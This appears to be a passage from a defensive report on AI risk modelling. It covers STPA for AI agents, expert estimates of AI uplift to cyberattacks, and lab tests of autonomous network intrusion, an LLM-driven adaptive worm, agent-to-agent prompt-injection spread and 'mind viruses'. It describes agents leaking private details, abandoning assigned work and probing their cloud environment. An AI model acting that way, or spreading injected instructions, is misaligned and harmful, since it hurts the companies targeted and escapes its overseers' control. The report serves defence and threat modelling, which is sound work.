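Neither study establishes that STPA finds more than other methods would. Barrett and colleagues say that they made no comparison. Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods and explained why they passed them over, but didn't try them on the same company:

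- Fault tree analysis works back from an accident through the failures that could produce it. It assumes an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways in which each part can fail. It is less suited to problems that arise between working parts.
- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for deviations from what a process should do. It assumes that each point in the process has a clear purpose.
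- Numerical risk models combine the probabilities of separate steps. Nobody has an accepted list of steps for loss of control, and there is no past catastrophe from which to estimate frequencies.

These reasons are sensible, but the difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. An engineer using FMEA on the grid control room would probably find the failed communications link, because a part has broken, but could more easily miss the hot afternoon.

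Leveson and Thomas claim that in many evaluations STPA found every scenario that the traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but also took the longest. Experienced analysts may be faster, and 21 students is a small group, but a company shouldn't adopt STPA expecting to save time.

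### Dependence on the diagram and the analyst

Two careful teams could draw the same control room differently and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this is true of all three of their methods, and they present their results as one defensible analysis among several. They reply that the methods make analysts write down their judgements so that others can check them.

Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling an arrow in the diagram generally does little harm. If a team draws the assistant's recommendation as feedback rather than as an order, it will still consider a late recommendation, but in the fourth step instead of the third. Leaving an arrow out is more serious. If nobody draws the neighbouring grid company that reuses the assistant's output, the team has no reason to consider what might happen there.

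Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to carry out the last step, intended to help beginners who get stuck and to expose gaps. Analysts sort scenarios into four classes. In the first two, the controller decides badly, either despite correct information or because the information is wrong. In the other two, a correct order doesn't get through, or it gets through but doesn't have the expected effect. A reviewer can then easily see if a class is empty. This helps the team check the scenarios against the diagram, but to check the diagram against the real control room, they would have to show it to the operators who work there.

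Carlucci and colleagues used these classes with the help of a language model, which drafted about 250 scenarios. A second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general ones. The researchers warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and that the list may be incomplete.

### No probabilities

STPA is a worst-case method, so it lists what could happen without estimating how likely any of it is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to. But the altered manual and the failed link lead to the same losses, so this ranking can't help a company decide which to deal with first.

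They leave out probabilities on purpose. Calculating the chance of an accident from the chance of each failure assumes that failures are random, and they argue that software and human failures are not. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their hazards, because estimates based only on public documents would look more precise than they are.

A company can do somewhat better by using frequencies from its own records where it has them. A grid operator, for example, probably knows how often its load readings freeze, though it may have no data on how often attackers alter manuals. It can also prioritise cheap safeguards that prevent several scenarios at once, such as the check before switching, since these are worth having whichever scenario is most likely.

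### When the agent changes the diagram

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, which list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. The harm comes from combining a tool that reads private events with one that sends messages.

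An agent with $n$ tools has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of tools for a team to consider, so three tools give three pairs and 30 tools give 435, plus many more longer sequences. If the agent can also connect to new tools or pass work to other agents, it adds arrows to the diagram while it is running. Doshi and colleagues think general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because their scope is too wide for anyone to say precisely what they must not do. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and argues that analysts have to reinterpret the method's steps when a system has learned its behaviour.

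The usual reply is to repeat the analysis, which Leveson and Thomas say engineers must do for every planned change. Because STPA links each unsafe action to particular hazards and losses, a team can often tell which parts it needs to redo. A new tool, permission or model version should count as a planned change. Suppose the grid company lets the assistant operate the switches itself. A tired operator can no longer cause unsafe switching, but nobody is there to reject a bad recommendation either. The team would have to go through the four kinds of unsafe action again with the assistant as the controller.

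Software may reduce the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model fills in the standard parts of an STPA analysis and an engineer supplies the judgement. Its developers also applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard they found was that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system.

A team can't repeat the analysis every time an agent picks up a tool mid-task, but it can analyse every tool the agent is allowed to use and have separate software block the rest. Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing such limits outside the agent, including a rule that private details stay out of emails unless the user agrees. They tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were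 added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built this for a working agent, and it depends on somebody correctly labelling what is private. It also makes the agent less flexible, which is acceptable in a control room but may not be for a general assistant.

Other changes happen without anyone asking for a new permission. Operators might spend two minutes checking each recommendation at first, then approve them in five seconds after a quiet year. The diagram looks the same, but it no longer describes a real check. Leveson and Thomas recommend identifying the assumptions behind an analysis and watching for signs that they are no longer true. The grid company could record how long approvals take and repeat the analysis if the time falls sharply.

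## Expert estimates: how much AI adds to attackers' capability

A grid company that uses STPA can learn how an altered manual might cause a blackout, but not how likely anyone is to alter one. AI could make such attacks more likely by making them cheaper or easier. In 2025 two research teams tried to quantify this uplift. One, at Google DeepMind, estimated what each stage of an attack costs and tested whether AI could lower the cost. The other, led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimated how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Hard data was scarce, so both teams relied heavily on experts' judgement.

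### The expensive stages of an attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, begin by criticizing the hacking tests that AI companies run, because a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle doesn't help defenders decide what to protect. They argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, so attacks that exploit one have largely been limited to well-funded groups. If AI did much of the work, more groups could afford them.

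Economists measure inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose doing the same with a basket of typical attacks. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect representative attacks. The team examined over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with breach investigations by the security firm Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and SQL injection.
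2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost attackers most.
3. Test an AI model on tasks that resemble those bottlenecks.
4. Combine the results into a score for how far the model could lower the cost of each type of attack.

The 12,000 attempts show what people wanted AI to do, but not how much it helped them. To find the bottlenecks, the team asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would cost to repeat 13 historical attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds breach. The experts assumed a Google specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the working days and direct expenses for each stage, and the team converted the days to money at a rate of $500,000 a year. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

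| Stage of the kill chain | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

These shares limit how much AI could save an attacker at any one stage. Halving the cost of weaponization would cut the average total by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%. Even if weaponization cost nothing, almost two-thirds of the total would remain, so AI would have to help at several stages to reduce costs drastically.

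The figures may not apply to ordinary crime. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, and a single case can shift the averages a lot. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%. Many criminals also rent their malware, so they probably spend much less on weaponization than Stuxnet's creators did.

The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection but about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Newer models can break into whole simulated company networks unaided, so these scores are out of date.

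The method is still useful, but it has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend measuring how much time AI saves, but they report success rates. A model that solves 40% of the tasks at a stage does not necessarily cut the time spent on that stage by 40%, and it may save much less if someone has to check every answer.

### A year of ransomware without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate harm directly. They built models of nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur's phishing to a state's theft of missile designs. In each one, the expected harm per year is the product of four factors:

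$$\text{harm} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success. To find the uplift, the team estimates these factors for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, then for a world in which attackers have full use of it.

Murray and colleagues published one baseline in full. It covers criminal groups of about ten people who enter small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, steal and encrypt files, and demand a ransom. The researchers divided the attack using the tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's technique catalogue, and assumed that reconnaissance and preparation would always succeed.

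| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
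| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of completing the technical steps and a 1.9% chance of also getting paid. The most likely number of groups is 10, with 200 attempts each, which would mean about 38 paid ransoms a year. (The full model draws values from the whole of each range, so its totals differ.)

Parts of this baseline are little more than educated guesses. The team calculated the number of groups by multiplying an estimated 700 criminal affiliates by a series of rough fractions, and the plausible range is 1 to 40. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between separate estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The two higher estimates already assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, which is more than the table implies. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so better data may not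 exist.

The estimated ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is more reliable than either total, because some errors cancel out. If there are 20 groups instead of the assumed 10, both totals double and this ratio, the uplift, stays the same.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a small check on the baseline figures. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave all 12 to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors, but there was only one reviewer, and an expert might not notice if a true value of 50% had been changed to 65%.

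### How small improvements multiply

An attack with several necessary steps can become much more likely to succeed even if AI helps only modestly with each. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and that success at one has no bearing on the others. The overall chance is

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

If AI raises each step to 0.7, it becomes

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

Overall success has risen from about 3% to 17%, more than five times, although no single step improved by more than 40%.

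A large improvement at one bottleneck can have a similar effect. Suppose four steps each succeed 80% of the time and the fifth only 10%, so the whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time. Raising the weak step to 50% multiplies the overall success rate by five, to about 20%. Making one of the strong steps certain would multiply the overall rate by only 1.25.

A company that watches for a single dramatic new ability, such as finding unknown flaws, could therefore miss an equally large uplift from modest help at every step. The same arithmetic applies to defence. In the ransomware example, better backups that cut the chance of effective encryption from 80% to 40% would halve the total, as would better patching that cut the chance of entry from 60% to 30%.

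The example also shows a limit on uplift. If AI made every technical step certain to succeed, the overall success rate would rise about sixteenfold, to 30%. It would rise further only if AI also persuaded more victims to pay.

### From test scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests to estimate how much AI raises each factor. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

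The experts estimated what an attacker could do with a model that solved every task up to a given difficulty but usually failed at anything harder. For example, Murray and colleagues might ask how likely a criminal group was to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its model could solve. The experts had to consider the model's wider abilities as well as the task. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then revised their answers.

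This took so much effort that the team did it for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They also used a simulated panel for all nine scenarios, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five characters, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

The team combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how quantities depend on each other. Test scores influence the four factors, and the chance of success at each step depends on the attacker having completed the previous one. A program then repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This produces a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

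### What the panels found

The simulated panel's estimates implied that the best AI available in October 2025 increased harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Estimated harm rose most for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personal messages. The estimates were significantly higher still when the panel assumed that AI could solve even the hardest test tasks.

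Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall may be an artefact, because the experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, with fewer extreme values, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect.

None of the four factors drove the uplift consistently. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because attackers who strike more often also risk attracting the police. In their summary, Murray and colleagues list initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (such as encrypting files) as the attack tactics that gained most. Their detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied between scenarios, and in some, AI even appeared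 to make initial access harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates, which may therefore understate the uplift considerably.

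The human experts also disagreed, often about matters other than technical skill. Some doubted that AI would bring many new ransomware groups into the market, because newcomers need a reputation and criminal contacts. LockBit, once the leading ransomware service, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old, freely available ransomware. The experts disagreed strongly about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. A study of negotiation could therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another hacking test.

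Some answers suggest that the task was too hard. One expert, apparently by mistake, gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, although their instructions said that the stronger model could do everything the weaker one could.

### When the steps are not independent

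The five-step calculation assumes that success at one step says nothing about the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models assume independence between their parameters and that this is "rarely justified". A model that helps write malware, for example, probably also helps hide it. (Murray is an author of this report too.)

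Ignoring such links can cause an error as large as the uplift itself. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, and half have strong defences, so that each succeeds 20% of the time. The average for every step is 0.5, which suggests an overall chance of 3%. But the true figure is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8^5 + 0.2^5) \approx 0.16$$

because an attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a weak company.

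Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. In this example, the correct answer for the second step would be 0.68 rather than 0.5. The method works if experts adjust their answers this way and account for the whole attack so far, which is hard to do by intuition. Modelling every link between parameters explicitly would also be laborious, since five parameters have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating so many relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes.

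### Hacking tests as stand-ins for attacks

The simulated experts estimated the greatest uplift for the phishing scenario, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures the ability to deceive people. The experts had to guess how persuasive a model would be from how well it solved technical puzzles. Their conclusion may well be right, but the test scores are weak evidence for it.

Murray and colleagues also had to simplify the scores to fit the question. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. They represented this result as a model that could find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. The real agent had found only two of those 14, but also three much harder flaws. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect, and it could make the estimates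 too high or too low.

Jackson and colleagues report wide agreement that such tests are best at showing whether an ability exists, not how often people will use it or with what result. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with new measures, and both assumptions tend to raise the estimates. But nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so the workshop participants suggested treating the results of many such models as lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough for a company deciding which defence to buy, but it is much less suitable for a regulator who wants to show that the risk from a model stays below some limit.

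Newer models may also be too capable for the tests. Murray and colleagues chose tests that the best models were still far from completing, because models that solve every task get the same score even if one is far more capable. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the tasks it attempted in 2025. Once models solve every task, the expert estimates based on their scores will also be the same, and the team would need harder tests and a new round of estimates.

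The baseline will become outdated too. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, researchers will have fewer attacks carried out without AI to compare against. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may then be able to measure uplift only through experiments in which some volunteers have AI and others don't.

Simulated panels could make frequent updates affordable, but five experts simulated by the same model are likely to share its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues add a concern about circularity, because AI models would be estimating the danger of AI models. They favour combining simulated panels with human oversight and building several risk models on different assumptions. If those risk models give different loss estimates but all show that better backups would prevent more harm than staff training, a company can still prioritise backups.

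### The kill chain with new measurements

Both teams keep the classic description of an attack as a series of steps. Rodriguez and colleagues use Lockheed Martin's seven stages and record what each one costs. Murray and colleagues use ATT&CK's tactics and record how likely each is to succeed, partly because they expect likelihood to apply to more kinds of risk than cost does. These measurements help defenders more than the names of the steps alone, because they show where AI is changing the attack most. They also make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts ten times the losses and losses stay flat, the modellers have to explain why, whereas a warning of "significant" uplift is compatible with almost any outcome.

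The steps are still based on attacks by people. Jackson and colleagues point out that frameworks such as ATT&CK do not account for AI systems that act as attackers in their own right. An agent like the one in the GTG-1002 campaign, which chose much of its own route through its victims' networks, might improve several steps at once or skip some of them. Murray and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit entirely new kinds of attack. If nobody could carry out an attack before AI, the baseline is zero and the increase can't be expressed as a multiple of it.

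## Laboratory tests: attack capability and spread between systems

Researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets, instead of asking experts how much AI would help an attacker. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in every run that finished, two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network it had built. Three other studies from 2026 tested whether an attack can spread by itself between computers or between AI agents.

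### Zero Energy

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and the hardest so far is Zero Energy.

Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted path. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes the network as "threat-modelled". The models therefore found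 routes through a network whose designers had already considered how someone might attack it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50, and involved no human help. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

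The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results therefore don't describe what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The runs are therefore weaker evidence about how the models would do from the planned starting point.

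GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it can reliably beat this network under these conditions. But the runs tested only one network, and another might have fewer mistakes in it. The security company Irregular, which also built the environment for Anthropic's hacking tests, tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

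This matters for OpenAI's rating of these models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. The two assessments can both be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range, and a network that follows many good practices can still be easier to break into than the best-protected systems.

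GPT-5.6 Sol's successors improved on it more in whole attacks than in single tasks. On Irregular's individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. Gains at each step multiply over a long attack, so a model that improves modestly on short tests can become much better at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

### Ranking attackers by skill

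Many threat models rank attackers by skill, for example as amateurs, criminal gangs and state agencies. A small company might plan for the first two and accept the risk from state agencies, because people who can find a new route through a well-built network are rare and expensive. The Zero Energy results weaken this argument. At the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for a specialist in their cost estimates, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of work. (An attacker would have other costs, such as choosing a victim and making money from the break-in.)

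Skill has also served as a rough sign that an attacker has money, patience and a clear objective, because highly skilled groups tend to have all three. If a model can supply the skill, a team has to consider separately who would want to attack, what access they already have, and whether they can use a capable model without its safeguards. For example, a dismissed employee with a grudge and a working password would rank low on skill but high on motive and access.

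Human skill may still matter for staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it was much better at breaking in. A company that monitors its network well may therefore still have an advantage over an attacker who relies entirely on a model.

Most AI-assisted attacks are less sophisticated than the ones in AISI's test. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the tools give them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. For now, a company should worry mainly that familiar attacks will arrive faster and more often.

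That could change if openly available models catch up. AISI found that their lag behind the best closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It cautions that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do, safeguards on the closed models will have given defenders extra months to prepare, but probably not years.

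In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advises all organisations to reassess their risk. The NCSC's practical advice is to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). These measures help against attackers of any skill level, so a company can adopt them without first deciding how to rank its attackers.

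### A worm that adapts to each machine

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. The WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, but like other worms it carried a fixed set of exploits, so companies could protect themselves by patching the flaws it used. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a worm could instead use a language model to work out a suitable attack for each machine.

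Guan and colleagues released the worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated smart devices. The worm ran for seven days without human help. They repeated the experiment 15 times and measured each stage separately.

| Stage | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Flaws the worm correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which it gained administrator access | 23.1 |
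| Machines on which it started a working copy of itself | 20.4 |

The worm gained administrator access to 70% of the 33 machines and copied itself to 62%. (Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but this appears to be the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 flaws.)

Measuring each stage separately shows where the worm had trouble. It was good at finding flaws but often failed to turn them into administrator access. Once it had that access, it copied itself about 88% of the time. Defenders should therefore concentrate on the earlier stages, for instance by limiting which accounts have administrator rights.

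The worm's individual attacks often failed, but one copy could return to a machine that another had failed to take over. Copies also made further copies, for up to seven generations.

The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Advisories help customers decide what to patch, but attackers can use them to find targets. If worms can act on an advisory within days, a company that patches once a month will be exposed for a long time after each announcement.

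Guan and colleagues used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. The worm ran the model on suitable machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account, which is how Anthropic could stop the users it banned.

This worm spread slowly, reaching an average of about three new machines a day, although nobody was resisting it and every machine had at least one planted flaw. A test on 33 machines can't show how quickly it would spread through a large network, but a security team that isolated infected machines within hours would probably have a good chance of containing a worm spreading at this speed. A faster or stealthier version would be harder to contain, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm.

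### AgentWorm

An attack can also spread between AI agents without breaking into a computer in the usual way. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated in February. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations, and its agents can interact in group chats and on a social network for AI systems.

Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if the attacker's text survived a restart and took effect again afterwards, and the agent passed it on without further help from the attacker. These three conditions resemble the persistence, final action and lateral movement stages of the promptware kill chain. That chain was based on separate incidents, whereas AgentWorm repeats the stages in each new victim.

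The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, combining five language models, three harmful actions and three routes of infection (a web page, a malicious add-on and a direct message). The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The add-on was the most effective route, with a success rate of 82%, and it worked against all five models. If each route had the same number of trials, the other two would have averaged a little over 50%.

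The worm spread through up to five agents in a row. When it travelled as text, the models tended to reword it, and it eventually stopped working. This rewording naturally limits some outbreaks, but it doesn't change a web page or an add-on that one agent recommends to another.

The 63% is an average over combinations that the researchers chose, and the agent faced the attack in every trial. It is therefore not the chance that a real OpenClaw agent will become infected. In real use, an agent might rarely meet an infected one, or its owner might have chosen safer settings.

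OpenClaw can run an agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and this stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the critical controls switched on. A threat model for an agent should therefore record which protections are on, since a list of the available ones could make the agent seem safer than it is. The attack also worked about as well on Hermes Agent, which another team had developed independently, as on OpenClaw.

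### Ideas that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes agents persuading one another. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes agents that adopt it to pass it on. The messages that spread it needn't contain anything a security filter would recognise as an attack.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for up to 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent an idea to spread and allowed it only to send messages. At the end, another model examined the other five agents' memory files. An agent counted as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its file.

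The ideas ranged from whale conservation to AI dominance over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and the results depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the idea of AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was susceptible to the whale conservation idea. In one run, a team of Haiku agents started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memories.

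Even a harmless idea can make a company's project fail if it distracts agents from their work. A team that looks only for dangerous content might miss this, so it should also check whether its agents are still doing their assigned work. The harmful idea, AI dominance, had more serious effects. In one run, agents abandoned their coding task and began probing the cloud environment they were running in.

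How widely ideas spread depended heavily on which agents could message each other. Ideas spread fairly well when the first agent could message all the others, but few agents adopted them when it could reach only one, which then had to pass them on. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune.

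Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They had refined their messages over several rounds, which made them unusually good at spreading, so the results are closer to a deliberate attack than to an idea that arises by chance. The memory test may miss some infections, since DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write to its memory in one of the benign cases, apparently because it wasn't capable enough. The warning is worth adding because it takes little effort, but an attacker who knew about it might find messages that work despite it.

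### When an outbreak grows

Whether an infection takes over a network or dies out depends on the attack's success rate, how many other agents each infected agent meets, and how soon someone cleans it up. A simple model that epidemiologists use for diseases applies here too.

Divide time into cycles, such as rounds of messages between agents. Suppose an infected agent contacts $c$ uninfected agents per cycle and infects each with probability $p$. On average it causes

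$$\beta = c \times p$$

new infections per cycle. Let $\gamma$ be the recovery rate, the share of infected agents that defenders clean up per cycle. While most agents are still uninfected, the number of infected agents changes from $I_t$ to

$$I_{t+1} = I_t\,(1 + \beta - \gamma)$$

so the outbreak grows if $\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$ and shrinks if it is smaller.

With 3 contacts and an infection probability of 0.16, $\beta$ is 0.48. The table shows what would happen to 10 infected agents in a very large network at three recovery rates.

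| Recovery rate per cycle | Average time an agent stays infected | Infected agents after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 cycles | About 358 |
| 0.25 | 4 cycles | About 79 |
| 0.50 | 2 cycles | About 8 |

The agents, flaw and attack are the same in all three rows, and only the speed of the clean-up differs. A severity score for the flaw would be the same in each row, so a threat model should record the expected clean-up time alongside the flaw.

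People often summarise an outbreak by its basic reproduction number, $R_0$, which is the average number of infections that one case causes before it recovers. In this model it is

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

and the outbreak grows if it is above 1. In the example, $R_0$ is 9.6 at a recovery rate of 0.05 and 0.96 at a rate of 0.50. The threshold of 1 applies only to this ratio. Someone who applied it to $\beta$, which is 0.48 in both cases, would wrongly conclude that the outbreak dies out at either recovery rate.

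A defender doesn't need a perfect fix if other measures help. Suppose a filter halves the infection probability to 0.08, which reduces $\beta$ to 0.24. The outbreak still grows if the recovery rate is 0.05, but it shrinks if the rate is 0.25. Neither the filter nor the faster clean-up would be enough alone. Reducing contacts also lowers $\beta$. If the office assistant needed an employee's approval before writing to other companies' assistants, it would probably reach fewer of them per cycle.

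Cycles can also be very short. In the grid example, containing the assistant took about 30 minutes from the start of its unsafe behaviour. A team that fast will often clean up an infected agent before it infects another if agents contact each other once an hour, but if they do so once a minute, each infected agent has about 30 chances to spread the attack. A team should therefore compare its detection-to-containment time with how often its agents communicate, and may have to let software disconnect infected agents automatically.

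Clean-up also has to remove the cause. If defenders restore agents without fixing the flaw, the same attack can infect them again. In a simple version of the model that allows this, the infection eventually settles at a share of

$$1 - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

of all agents, provided $\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$. With $\beta$ at 0.48, that is about 90% of agents at a recovery rate of 0.05 and 48% at 0.25. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of their worm can take over a cleaned machine again. A company that restores its machines one by one from backups could therefore stay infected indefinitely.

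### How far the tests resemble real networks

The experiments simplified the real world in different ways.

| Test | What the researchers attacked | Weaknesses | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | One simulated company network | None planted, but a setup error gave extra access | No active defenders |
| Adaptive worm | 33 virtual machines | At least one planted on each machine | Ordinary logging, but no active defence |
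| AgentWorm | Real OpenClaw software on an isolated network | Those of the default settings | Researchers tested protections separately |
| Mind viruses | Small groups of agents | The models' own susceptibility | None, except when researchers added a warning |

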